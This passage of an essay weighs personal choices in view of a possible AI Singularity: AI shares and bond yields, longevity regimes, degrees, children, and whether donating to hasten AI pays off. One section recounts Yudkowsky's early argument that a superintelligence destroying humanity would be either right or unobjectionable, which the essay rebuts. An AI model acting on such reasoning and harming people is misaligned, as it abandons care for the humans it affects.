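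In the model, a Singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 75% of what it had. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times what they were, while other companies' dividends grow to only 1.2 times. Because AI shares pay out most when the household has become poorer, people will pay extra for them. If the chance of a Singularity is 1% a year, an AI share costs 26.5 times its annual dividend and any other share costs 13.3 times. If a Singularity also has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, the AI share costs only 20.5 times its dividend, since nobody would be alive to collect the higher payout in that case.

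The insurance is incomplete because much of the wealth will go to people whose assets the public can't buy. Founders hold large stakes, many companies aren't publicly traded yet, and some of the companies that will eventually succeed don't exist yet. The insurance is also expensive. Suppose the forty-year-old lost 25% of her $60,000 income, or $15,000 a year. Each $1 of AI dividends would grow by $2.20, so she would need shares that now pay about $6,800 a year to make up the loss. At 26.5 times the dividend, those shares would cost about $181,000, or three years of her income before tax.

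AI shares also do badly in Schrager's disappointing future, when the data centres don't pay off. Someone who works in AI and has her savings in AI shares would then lose both her job and her savings. A nurse or a teacher would keep her job, and if AI did replace her, the shares would probably have done well. A fund that owns the whole market holds many AI companies, so most pension savers have some of this insurance without having chosen it.

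Fox's portfolio had three parts: ordinary investments, a spread of companies working on new technology, and contributions to research that might make the Singularity go well. He considered whether even a selfish person might prefer the third to a pension. That choice would make sense if the outcome will be either wonderful or terrible, a single laboratory has a good chance of tipping it, and ordinary investments will lose their meaning. He called that combination "a very long shot". A selfish person could also let others pay for the research. If a good outcome is worth $10 million to her and her $1,000 donation makes it more likely by one in a billion, the donation is worth one cent to her. A person may still have good reasons to donate, but they have to include other people's interests.

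### What bond prices imply

The Euler equation suggests that long-term interest rates would already be high if investors expected a Singularity soon. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this holds whether investors expect AI to bring growth of more than 30% a year or to kill everyone, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead. In data on inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and in surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. They preferred bonds to shares because the effect on share prices is ambiguous. Faster growth raises profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

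Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets are badly wrong.

If every investor thought there was a 90% chance that money would be useless to them in twenty years, they would want ten times the usual repayment on a twenty-year loan, which would add about 12 percentage points to the annual rate. A 59% chance, the forty-year-old's figure for her savings, would add about 4.6 points, and a 10% chance only about half a point. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole don't share her confidence, though they may still take the idea seriously. In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative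 AI* (2026) why the growth that Silicon Valley expects wasn't showing up in interest rates.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in interest rates rather than their level. The latest version follows yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that explosive growth was nearer. The fall was concentrated around releases after which the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier, and yields barely changed around the others.

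Because plenty of other news reached the markets in those years, Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with randomly chosen ones, checked that no three releases were responsible for the pattern, and allowed for economic surprises and market volatility. The fall in yields around the good-news releases mostly remained. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the test. By Andrews and Farboodi's summary, it found that yields fell when a company kept its model to itself and rose when it published the model for anyone to run.

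In the simplest model, the fall means that an average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 points. Over twenty years, that lower annual chance adds up to roughly two points. It would be strange if impressive new AI models made investors think a Singularity *less* likely, and economists have proposed several other explanations for the fall.

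One explanation is that the gains go to other people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in models like this, good news about AI makes shareholders richer, but the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Another explanation, from Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author, is that AI will make the US government better able to pay its debts, making its bonds safer. They argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that falling yields needn't be bad news for AI optimists.

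Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right. Maresca alone has produced one model in which the prospect of AI raises safe rates above 10% and another in which it lowers them almost to zero. The low rates that Chow and colleagues pointed to are therefore weaker evidence against a near Singularity than they seemed in 2023. These low rates should still reduce the forty-year-old's 90% confidence a little, because investors as confident as she is that everyone will be rich would have little reason to lend at them.

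If she thinks the market is wrong, she can act on that without risking much. Suppose she has a long mortgage at a low fixed rate and an extra $1,000. Paying off part of the mortgage early would save her some payments in the 2040s, when she thinks money may be useless. If she keeps the $1,000 in a savings account or in shares instead, she gives up little when the interest rates are similar, and she has the money available if she loses her job to AI.

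## Health, training and having children

The forty-year-old can change how much she saves each month. Decisions about her health, a long training course or having a child are much harder to revise, because the results take years to arrive and she can't go back and choose again.

### Staying alive until the medicine arrives

In *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, Andrew Steele (2026) wonders whether people now in middle age could narrowly miss a cure for ageing. He compares them to an elf from *The Lord of the Rings* who oversleeps and reaches the docks a few minutes after the last ship has sailed for the Undying Lands. If so, dying early means losing more potential years of life than it used to.

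Suppose a fatal accident at 50 would normally take 35 years from the forty-year-old's life. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a good Singularity would have added another 100, she would lose 85 years on average. Removing a one-in-1,000 risk of such an accident then raises her life expectancy by 31 days instead of 13. Kurzweil tells people to wear seatbelts, exercise and avoid extreme sports, according to MIT Technology Review. She should do most of that whatever she believes. Her belief matters for precautions that otherwise wouldn't quite be worth the trouble, such as giving up a motorcycle she enjoys.

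This reasoning depends on her optimism. Someone who thinks AI will kill everybody in ten years expects to lose at most ten years of life by dying today, and so has less reason to give up the motorcycle.

Kurzweil himself does much more. He calls his supplement programme "bridge one" in an interview that Chin reposted in *Google's Ray Kurzweil on the quest to live forever*. It only has to keep him alive until bridge two, when biotechnology can reprogram the body away from disease. *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan* (2024), an extract from one of his books, describes the other bridges. He predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots in the blood will destroy germs and take over the work of failing organs, and that by the mid-2040s people will be able to back up their minds like computer files.

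Kurzweil could stop worrying about old age before the last bridge, once medicine reaches "longevity escape velocity". By this he means the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. The biological theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025).

Kurzweil has reduced the number of pills he takes. In his book *Fantastic Voyage* he explained why he took 250 a day. Calvin Chimes' *Ray Kurzweil searches for immortality* (2014) cites an interview in which he gave a figure of about 150, and TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reports that he was down to 80 by 2024. He has put the cost at a few thousand dollars a year. As evidence that the programme works, he says that his measurements are in the ideal range, that scans show no plaque in his arteries, and that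 tests put his biological age below his actual age. Entrepreneur's *Here's What Futurist Ray Kurzweil Is Ingesting* reports that at 67 he put his biological age in the late forties.

These results don't show that the pills are responsible. He also eats berries and oily fish, and he is well off. According to The New Yorker, the richest Americans live a dozen years longer than the poorest, so he might have done just as well without supplements. To find out, researchers would have to compare many people who take them with similar people who don't.

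The book also describes spending one day a week at a clinic for intravenous vitamins, acupuncture and chelation, a treatment that removes metals from the blood. Science-Based Medicine, a website where doctors and scientists criticise unproven treatments, introduces the regime by remarking that people have written much nonsense about longevity medicine. The time alone is a serious drawback, since one day a week for twenty years comes to about 2.9 years. If the forty-year-old would lose 85 years by dying early, the clinic would have to cut her risk of early death by more than three percentage points just to make up for the time spent there.

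In 2024, Kurzweil expected "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity by around 2030. By July 2026 he was saying about 2032, as Ynetnews reported in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*. He expects AI to generate millions of possible treatments and test them on "simulated humans" by 2030, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*. Most of the therapies are still being tested in cells, animals or small early trials. One company planned to start the first human trial of partial cellular reprogramming, which aims to make old cells work like young ones, in 2026. The trial is for damage to the optic nerve, a much narrower goal than treating old age.

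S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". A November 2026 report by 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site, gives his reasons. He and his colleagues studied eight of the longest-lived countries, along with Hong Kong and the United States. In the eight countries and Hong Kong, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, but the gains mostly slowed over that period. Most of the twentieth century's gains came from saving children and young adults, and those gains can't be repeated.

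The same report cites American life tables in which a man of 60 can expect to live 21.79 more years and a man of 61 can expect 21.04. His remaining life expectancy falls by only nine months over the year because he has survived that year's risks. Medicine would have to add nine months a year to keep it from falling. Kurzweil says medicine now adds about four, but a gain of 6.5 years over 29 years is less than three months a year.

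A believer could fairly reply that trends from before 2019 reveal little about what superintelligent machines will do. But proving that a treatment adds twenty years of life takes a long time, because patients have to live through those years. Even if machines simulated patients, doctors would need to check the results against people who had actually aged. The forty-year-old might have to choose among unproven life-extending treatments for decades. In the meantime, she has more to gain from treatments that have already passed trials than from an expensive regime that one patient is enthusiastic about.

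Her belief might even justify delaying some treatment. In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) says he is a bit more willing to live with trouble in his wrists and other joints because medicine may soon improve faster than it has in the past. Waiting makes sense when treatment means discomfort now for a slow improvement later, but not when the condition might kill her before a better treatment arrives.

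### Whether a long training course still pays

In *Mourning a life without AI*, Nikola Jurkovic lists a long education among the choices that make much less sense if superintelligence arrives within ten years. How much less sense it makes depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive in each year.

A 25-year-old can work for 40 years, or take a four-year degree and then work for 36. If nothing disrupts the labour market, the degree has to raise their pay by about 11% (40/36 − 1) to break even. This ignores fees and counts a dollar in 2060 the same as a dollar today.

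Now suppose that there is a 10% chance each year that human labour loses its market value for good. Over twenty years this adds up to 88%, close to the forty-year-old's 90% for a Singularity. If *s* is the chance of getting through a year without the change, here 0.9, the graduate's pay has to be

(1 − s⁴⁰) ÷ (s⁴ − s⁴⁰)

times what he would earn without the degree. He can expect 9.9 years of pay if he starts work now and 6.4 if he studies first, so the degree has to raise his pay by about 54%. He gives up the four years of pay he was surest of getting, in return for higher pay in years that may never come.

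| When human labour loses its market value | Pay rise needed |
|---|---|
| Never | 11% |
| 2% chance each year | 16% |
| 10% chance each year | 54% |
| 90% chance, all of it in years 16 to 20 | 25% |
| 90% chance, all of it in years 1 to 5 | 77% |

The 2% row roughly matches the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose forecast implied a 40% chance by 2050. The people in the last two rows are equally sure of a Singularity within twenty years, but one needs a pay rise three times as large as the other does. A degree that raised pay by 40% would be a good investment for the person who needs the smaller rise and a bad one for the other.

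Shorter courses are much safer. If the risk of disruption is 10% a year, a one-year course has to raise pay by about 11% to break even, the same raise a four-year degree would need in a world without disruption.

Fees raise all of these figures. The figures also rise because the cousin might lose his wages and get no share of the riches, in which case he would badly need his savings from four more years of work.

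The calculation also assumes that AI threatens every job equally. If it doesn't, his choice of subject may matter more than the length of the degree. Suppose the degree leads to work with a 5% yearly risk, while the work he could do now has a 10% risk. He can then expect 13.7 years of pay as a graduate, compared with 9.9 without the degree, so the degree would be worth taking even if it cut his pay by a quarter.

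It is hard to know which jobs are safer. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, observed that all earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear now seemed wrong. He still recommended learning to code over other things, because if AI wiped out the demand for programmers, people would have bigger worries. That advice looks riskier now. A student who begins a four-year computing degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, two years after Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers.

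Kaufman suggests that anyone choosing a career ask how AI is likely to affect the field, how quickly, what regulations stand in the way, and whether the parts of the work they enjoy will grow or shrink. A nursing student might decide that a licensing rule will protect her job for longer than any technical obstacle. The cousin can also ask what he would have if he stopped after two years. A course that awards a useful qualification along the way has much more option value than one that awards it only at the end.

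The cousin may also want to study for its own sake. One reader of an essay on parenting expects machines to take over most paid work, and thinks people will then learn for pleasure, as they do in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. A strict believer could tell him to wait, since he will have plenty of time for philosophy after the Singularity. But if the cousin would enjoy the four years anyway, he doesn't need a 54% rise to make up for them.

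### Whether to have a child

*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN story, reports that Molly Kinder was walking home from dropping her children off at school in Washington in September 2026 when she read online warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who founded an organisation that studies AI and jobs, already knew the subject well. She said she responded "as a mother" (the wording in Vesti.bg's Bulgarian version of the story) and felt truly afraid for the first time of something outside her control. Liz Black, a 41-year-old writer, had thought hard about climate change before having her son three and a half years earlier, but she had not thought hard about superintelligent machines, which are now a constant worry at the back of her mind.

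The CNN story also cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. People can worry about this without changing their plans for a family, and Kinder and Black became mothers before they had this worry. So the polling doesn't measure how many people are having fewer children because of AI.

Jurkovic had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's, and now thinks he probably won't. He believes it is more likely than not that AI will have killed everyone within twenty years. A commenter who works in the field replied that he should say he doesn't *want* to raise a family, since people have always raised children for a world unlike their own. She put the chance of his family dying within twenty years far below 1%, so much of their disagreement about parenthood came from their different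 forecasts.

The forty-year-old's view is much closer to the commenter's. She puts the chance of extinction within twenty years at 9%, so she thinks a child born now would very probably reach adulthood. The case against having a child is weaker for her than for Jurkovic, though 9% is still a far higher risk than most parents expect.

Julia Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, thinks it is better to live a reasonably happy life that ends early than never to be born. Most children seem to her to enjoy life from about the age of one, so she thinks even five or ten more years would be well worth it for her own children. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. A commenter on Jurkovic's essay said he would want his parents to have had him even if they had known he would die at ten.

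Others disagree. One says that nobody chooses to have a child they *know* will die of cancer at ten, and that a child who learned her parents had expected her to miss growing up would feel they had played a cruel joke on her. Another reader answered that a child with cancer dies before her friends, while in an extinction they would all die together. Dying together might be less lonely, but the child's life would be just as short. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay on LessWrong has decided not to have children, expecting that they would die early.

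Wise's argument assumes that death is the worst that can happen. She says she hasn't properly thought through futures in which the child would live and suffer, and advises undecided people to think about them more. For anyone who takes such futures seriously, the prospect of a short happy childhood may not be enough to decide whether to have a child.

Some reasons for waiting are more hopeful. One commenter looks forward to becoming a parent after the Singularity, when he expects to offer a safe and healthy environment. Kaufman notes that children conceived a few years from now might benefit from embryo selection or even genome editing. He would weigh this against the possibility of never becoming a parent, and thinks AI could be a reason to have children later or earlier.

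The 40-year-old would be taking a large gamble by waiting to have a child. If she waits for the Singularity until she is 60, she has about a 50% chance of a future in which she is well cared for, and she would still need medicine that lets her have a child at that age. If she doesn't get both, she will never be a parent. Her 25-year-old cousin risks much less by waiting five years.

Mowshowitz tells almost everyone to go ahead and have children, except a very small number of people working on the problem. He thinks children make their parents' world better even if the world then ends. Wise is less sure that parenthood makes people more productive. She accepts that someone may put the work first, but thinks it would harm the field if choosing not to have children became a sign of dedication.

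Her own children go to the local public school. She compares parents today to people who trained their children as blacksmiths in 1750, when factories were coming. She points out that stopping in 1750 would have been a mistake because factories took a long time to arrive. She has made smaller changes that would do a family little harm if the forecast is wrong. She tries for "more grasshopper, less ant", with more hugs and more travel even when it means missing school.

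### Living normally

Mowshowitz thinks disaster is quite likely, but his main advice is that a normal life is worth living. A normal future could still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one will find the thought of it stressful. Their loved ones also need them to be ready. Living as if there were no tomorrow may be fun for a week or a month, but he expects it to feel empty long before even the shortest timelines run out. It also makes a mistake harder to admit, because someone who has given up a job and friends for a forecast has a lot to lose by doubting it.

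He recalls that RAND Corporation staff who planned American nuclear strategy paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to retire. He thinks this may not have been so foolish, given the close calls of the Cold War. But the war didn't come, and a person who skips a pension because of such a forecast bears the consequences if it is wrong. The consequences are more serious for someone who gives up having children, because saving more later can't make up for that.

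Kaufman argues for something similar without appealing to happiness. He expects extremely capable AI to make things either very good or very bad, and in both cases his private choices will hardly matter. For example, his savings will make no difference if everyone is rich or everyone is dead. His choices matter most if AI turns out to be no more important than the internet, so he plans for that case.

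This works only if the extremes cover nearly all the futures in which AI transforms the world. The forty-year-old also has to allow for a future in which the world gets rich but she doesn't share in the wealth. The usual plan of spending years retraining and putting all her money into a house might work badly in that future.

In 1948 C. S. Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb was coming, people should be working, reading, bathing the children and chatting over a pint when it came, not huddled together like frightened sheep. Wise finds this useful but thinks it undervalues the work of preventing the disaster. One of her readers suspected that many survivors of the atomic bombings would call Lewis's advice badly oversimplified or wrong.

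Living normally can also be a way to avoid thinking about the forecast. Mowshowitz says that many people keep what they have learned about AI separate from the rest of their lives. He considers this better than panic, but thinks that they and the world lose something by it. From outside, this avoidance can look like a considered decision to carry on, but someone who has thought the forecast through will usually find a few things to change. Kaufman, for example, books dance performances a year ahead and saves for retirement as before, but he now suspects that buying solar panels was a mistake because it tied up money he might need.

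## The argument for giving money to hasten the Singularity

So far the forty-year-old has treated the date of the Singularity as something to prepare for. If people can change the date, she could use her $1,000 to bring it nearer. The argument that she should do so has five premises:

1. A good Singularity will end most death and want.
2. Until it comes, about 170,000 people die every day.
3. Money spent on AI brings the date forward.
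4. One more donor's money also brings it forward, given what everyone else already spends.
5. Nothing else she could do with the money does more good.

If all five are true, she should give the $1,000 to whoever can speed up AI the most. Bringing the Singularity forward by one day would save as many people as live in a fair-sized city, so almost any other use of money would seem trivial by comparison.

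The daily figure comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades. But he is asking when humanity should launch superintelligence, and he doesn't claim that a private donor can change the date.

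### Yudkowsky's early case for speed

Yudkowsky once favored hastening the Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the Singularity "as fast as possible". He argued that delay would condemn many living people to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive.

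Yudkowsky defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and who "works to that end". This was stricter than Kurzweil's later definition, because thinking about the Singularity was not enough to qualify. Yudkowsky also graded the effort, giving 25% for helping when a chance turned up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them.

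Donors could qualify too. In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. None of them owes the others gratitude, because each is pursuing their own goal and using the others to reach it.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed creating the Singularity Institute, which would take tax-deductible donations and help pay for a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself. The institute later became known for trying to make superhuman AI safe, but it was first proposed as part of a plan to build it quickly. It would begin with one or two full-time programmers, and Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money, since even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80%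 of their funds from a few large donors.

Yudkowsky had another reason to hurry. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to lead to a short war that might kill everyone, and he wanted a superintelligence to exist first to prevent this. He opposed a ban on nanotechnology because he thought rogue states or terrorists would then develop it instead. No such war has happened, and nobody had built the seed AI by 2010. Someone who donated all her savings in 2000 to help build a superintelligence before the war would have been responding to an emergency that didn't happen.

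People who want AI to advance as fast as possible often call themselves accelerationists, and preventing deaths isn't always their main concern. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* presents helping to bring about a strange and wonderful future as meaningful, even if the next generation is made of silicon instead of carbon. The essay discusses Musk's comment that humanity may be a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.) This is a reason to want such successors to exist, but a weak reason to hurry, since they would presumably be just as wonderful if they came ten years later.

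### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The early case for hastening the Singularity depended on the belief that greater intelligence is good by default. Yudkowsky described in a series of autobiographical essays how he came to hold this belief and then gave it up. He grew up trusting technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a century ago, cars would have been outlawed to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky had used the same example in 2000 to argue against suppressing any technology.

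In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls coming across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knowing at once that he would spend his life trying to create one. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, the answer seemed obvious to him. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, so a much greater intelligence would surely have much better ethics.

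In 1997 Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to prove that building a superintelligence was right whether or not life has meaning. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs his reasoning. Suppose life has no meaning. Every outcome then has a value of zero, so we can ignore this possibility when calculating the expected value of an action. Now suppose life does have a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so we need something smarter than a human to find it for us. If the machine wiped out humanity, then on this reasoning either that would be right or nothing is right, and if nothing is right, no one has grounds to object.

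Yudkowsky had left out the possibility that people's lives matter, and that the machine can work this out but kills them anyway. He later realized he had assumed that any mind that discovered what was right would do it.

In September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the machines would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. This made little difference to his plans, because he reasoned that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years and might as well die giving birth to something greater. He said that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of the various outcomes were anywhere between 0% and 90%. That should have worried him, because if he would still want to hurry when everyone was likely to die, then saving 150,000 lives a day wasn't really his reason for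 hurrying.

Bostrom challenged Yudkowsky three months later. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a superintelligence might recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. He wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives and take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer", because people would choose the wrong values, and that they should instead program the machine to look for correct answers. Bostrom accepted "sooner is better" only as a rule of thumb, whereas Yudkowsky thought that delay always made things worse and that circumstances affected only how much. They have since nearly swapped positions, although Bostrom's present case for moving quickly often includes a short pause before full deployment.

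In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he finally gave up his earlier view while trying to write a science fiction story. The plot needed an imaginary physical effect that forces a particular outcome. The effect had no mind, yet it steered the future, much as human intelligence and natural selection do. He began to think of intelligence as an engine that pushes the world into a narrow range of outcomes. A designer could point the engine at any outcome, and making it more powerful wouldn't make the outcome better.

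Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, a flaw he had missed for six years. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

In the comments, a reader called Roko objected that not all minds work by maximising something, and that nobody has to build one that does. He may be right, but the early argument would still fail because it requires *every* sufficiently intelligent machine to be good. If some of the machines that people might build would be dangerous, a donor has to ask what her money will help to build and whether hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely.

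### Why certainty about the date doesn't help

Suppose the forty-year-old sets the danger aside. She is sure that the Singularity will be good and 99% sure that it will come in 2036. Being surer doesn't necessarily give her more reason to give. If she thinks it will come in 2036 whatever anyone does, she can't expect her $1,000 to make it come sooner.

In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky called anything that will happen regardless of what we do "destiny", and said that the Singularity was different because people would have to make it happen. He described *The Plan to Singularity* as an "interventionist timeline", which explains how to change the future rather than predicting it. The year 2010 was his guess at the deadline for reaching the Singularity before more destructive technologies arrived, not the date he thought most likely.

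He wasn't always consistent about this. In his reply to Bostrom he had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. If people can't slow the Singularity down, they probably can't speed it up either. Much later, in Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. Presumably other people would continue the work, in which case they would also have done much of what a donor pays for without the donation.

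The forty-year-old might instead be sure of 2036 because she expects companies to spend whatever it takes. In that case money does affect the date, but a Singularity that many people expect soon will already attract investors who hope to profit from it, and her gift would be added to their money.

A near date also limits the benefit of hastening the Singularity. If it is two years away, hastening it can prevent at most two years of deaths. A $1,000 gift won't come close to that limit, and it may not take effect in time. If a data centre takes two years to build, a gift made eighteen months before the Singularity helps pay for a building that opens too late.

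What she needs to know is how far the date responds to spending. Let ε (epsilon) be the percentage by which the remaining wait shrinks if everyone together spends 1% more each year until it ends. At full responsiveness, ε is 1, so 1% more money shortens the wait by 1%. If S is the world's yearly spending and T is the wait in years, the extra 1% costs 0.01 × S × T dollars in total and saves 0.01 × ε × T years. Dividing the years by the dollars gives

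years saved per dollar = ε ÷ S

The wait, T, has cancelled out. If one believer expects the Singularity in five years and another in fifty, but they agree about ε and S, they should expect the same gain from $1,000. Cutting the shorter wait by 1% saves less time, but it also costs less.

### What $1,000 might buy

To use the formula, she needs a figure for yearly spending on AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year. Some of this is unrelated to AI, and other companies also invest in AI, so the figure only roughly approximates the total. The calculation that follows is an illustration, not an estimate of what a real gift would do.

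At full responsiveness, adding $1,000 to $725 billion brings the date forward by 1,000 ÷ 725 billion of a year, or about 0.04 seconds. At 170,000 deaths a day, about two people die each second, so this averts about 0.09 deaths, at a cost of about $12,000 per death averted. Dividing $725 billion by the 62 million deaths in a year gives the same answer.

| Responsiveness (ε) | Time gained by $1,000 | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
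|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 seconds | 0.09 | $12,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 seconds | 0.009 | $117,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 seconds | 0.0009 | $1.2 million |

If she thinks the Singularity has only an 80% chance of going well, and counts a bad one merely as a wasted gift, the $12,000 rises to about $14,600. Going from 80% to complete certainty would therefore cut her cost by a fifth. She may never have thought about responsiveness, yet a mistake about it could easily change the cost by a factor of ten or a hundred.

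A defender would say that these deaths matter far more than ordinary ones, because anyone who survives until the Singularity may live for centuries. Bostrom assumes that medicine will then keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On that assumption, $117,000 per death is only about $84 per year of life.

But anyone she keeps alive until the Singularity by other means can expect the same long life. If a charity can prevent a child's death from malaria for a few thousand dollars, and the Singularity comes within twenty years, that child can expect the 1,400 years too. The long lives therefore don't make hastening the Singularity a better use of her money than the charity, which prevents each death for less money even if the date is fully responsive.

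The argument looked much better in 2000. If an institute with $1 million a year had been doing all the work that mattered, averting a death would have cost about two cents at full responsiveness ($1 million ÷ 55 million deaths a year). Even someone who saw only a one-in-100,000 chance that the institute was so important would have put the expected cost per death averted at about $1,800. Later events suggest that the chance was very small. The years 2005 and 2010 passed without a Singularity, and the systems of 2026 came out of an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars. To revive the argument today, a believer would have to find something equally neglected that the companies badly need but won't pay for.

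### Why the sum is probably too generous

Full responsiveness seems unlikely. Chip factories have limited capacity, so part of any extra money just raises chip prices. Doubling the staff also doesn't halve the time a three-month experiment takes.

The calculation also uses this year's spending, but it should probably use a later year's. Suppose the Singularity arrives once people have done a fixed amount of work. Then $1,000 of work done now leaves $1,000 less to do at the end, and the time saved depends on how fast money is being spent at that point. If yearly spending has quadrupled to $2.9 trillion, $1,000 saves only about 0.01 seconds, and the cost per death averted at full responsiveness rises from $12,000 to about $47,000. A gift might save more time if it paid for an early discovery that sped up all later work.

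The estimate also generously assumes that the Singularity prevents every death. If it prevents only half, saving each life costs twice as much. A delay before the new medicine reaches people makes no difference if its length is fixed, because the medicine still arrives 0.04 seconds earlier. But the medicine may have to wait for clinical trials or new hospitals that would be ready on the same day anyway, in which case having the AI slightly earlier saves no lives.

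She also has to get the money to people who will use it to speed up AI. The biggest AI developers look for customers and investors, not donations, so she might buy shares. On the stock market, her $1,000 goes to whoever sells her the shares, not to the company. Even if she buys new shares from the company, she may only displace another buyer. If just $10 of her $1,000 becomes investment that would not otherwise have happened, the cost per death averted is $1.2 million at full responsiveness and about $12 million at one-tenth.

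Unlike a donor, though, she still owns the shares. If they do as well as her other investments would have, her effect on the date, however tiny, has cost her nothing. That is a fair reason to buy them, but not to *give* money to hasten the Singularity.

Fox listed becoming a scientist or engineer as a third way to take part, besides donating and investing. Someone with a rare skill may contribute what a company can't easily buy. In *What job can I get to hasten the Singularity?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a person from Kentucky says hastening the Singularity is the only thing they want to do in life. They ask whether a laboratory in Louisville might be working on it and could at least offer a temporary job.

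Some of the answers implicitly addressed marginal impact. One person said that directing resources to those who can do the work would achieve more than serving as a foot soldier. Another told the questioner to think smaller, because no one person is going to invent the Singularity, and quoted a blog post that counts video games and iPhones among the milestones on the way to AI. Video games did help, because gamers paid for the development of graphics chips, which AI researchers later used to train their systems. Ordinary spending can therefore hasten AI a good deal, but a donor in 2000 who wanted to hasten it would probably not have thought of buying games.

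A participant in *What job can I get to hasten the Singularity?* thought the worst outcome was that "a bunch of nerds" would spend billions on new technologies and no Singularity would follow. The technologies might still be useful, which is some comfort to a donor who funds research nobody else would pay for. But companies already fund most of the work they expect to be useful enough to sell.

### Paying to hasten it for one's own sake

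The forty-year-old might also want to hasten the Singularity to improve her own chance of living to see it. The LessWrong post *Do not miss the cutoff for immortality* says readers have a significant chance of living forever as superintelligent beings. It argues that they can improve this chance by persuading others to make reaching the Singularity "as quickly and safely as possible" a project for all humanity.

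In 2000, Yudkowsky had no objection to people having selfish motives, or being "in it for the godhood", provided they believed that godhood would be available to everyone else as well. But if it would be available to everyone, a selfish person can let others pay for it, just as she could with research on making the Singularity go well. Fox called this a free-rider problem.

Suppose the forty-year-old has a 0.2% chance of dying in any one year. At full responsiveness, her $1,000 shortens the wait by 0.04 seconds, which raises her chance of living to see the Singularity by about three in a trillion. If living to see it is worth $100 million to her, the donation's benefit to her is worth about 0.03 cents.

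Suppose a billion people give $1,000 each. If the date remained fully responsive, their trillion dollars would bring it forward by nearly 1.4 years. This would be worth about $276,000 to her, far more than the $1,000 she gave. But she would be almost exactly $1,000 better off still if everyone except her paid.

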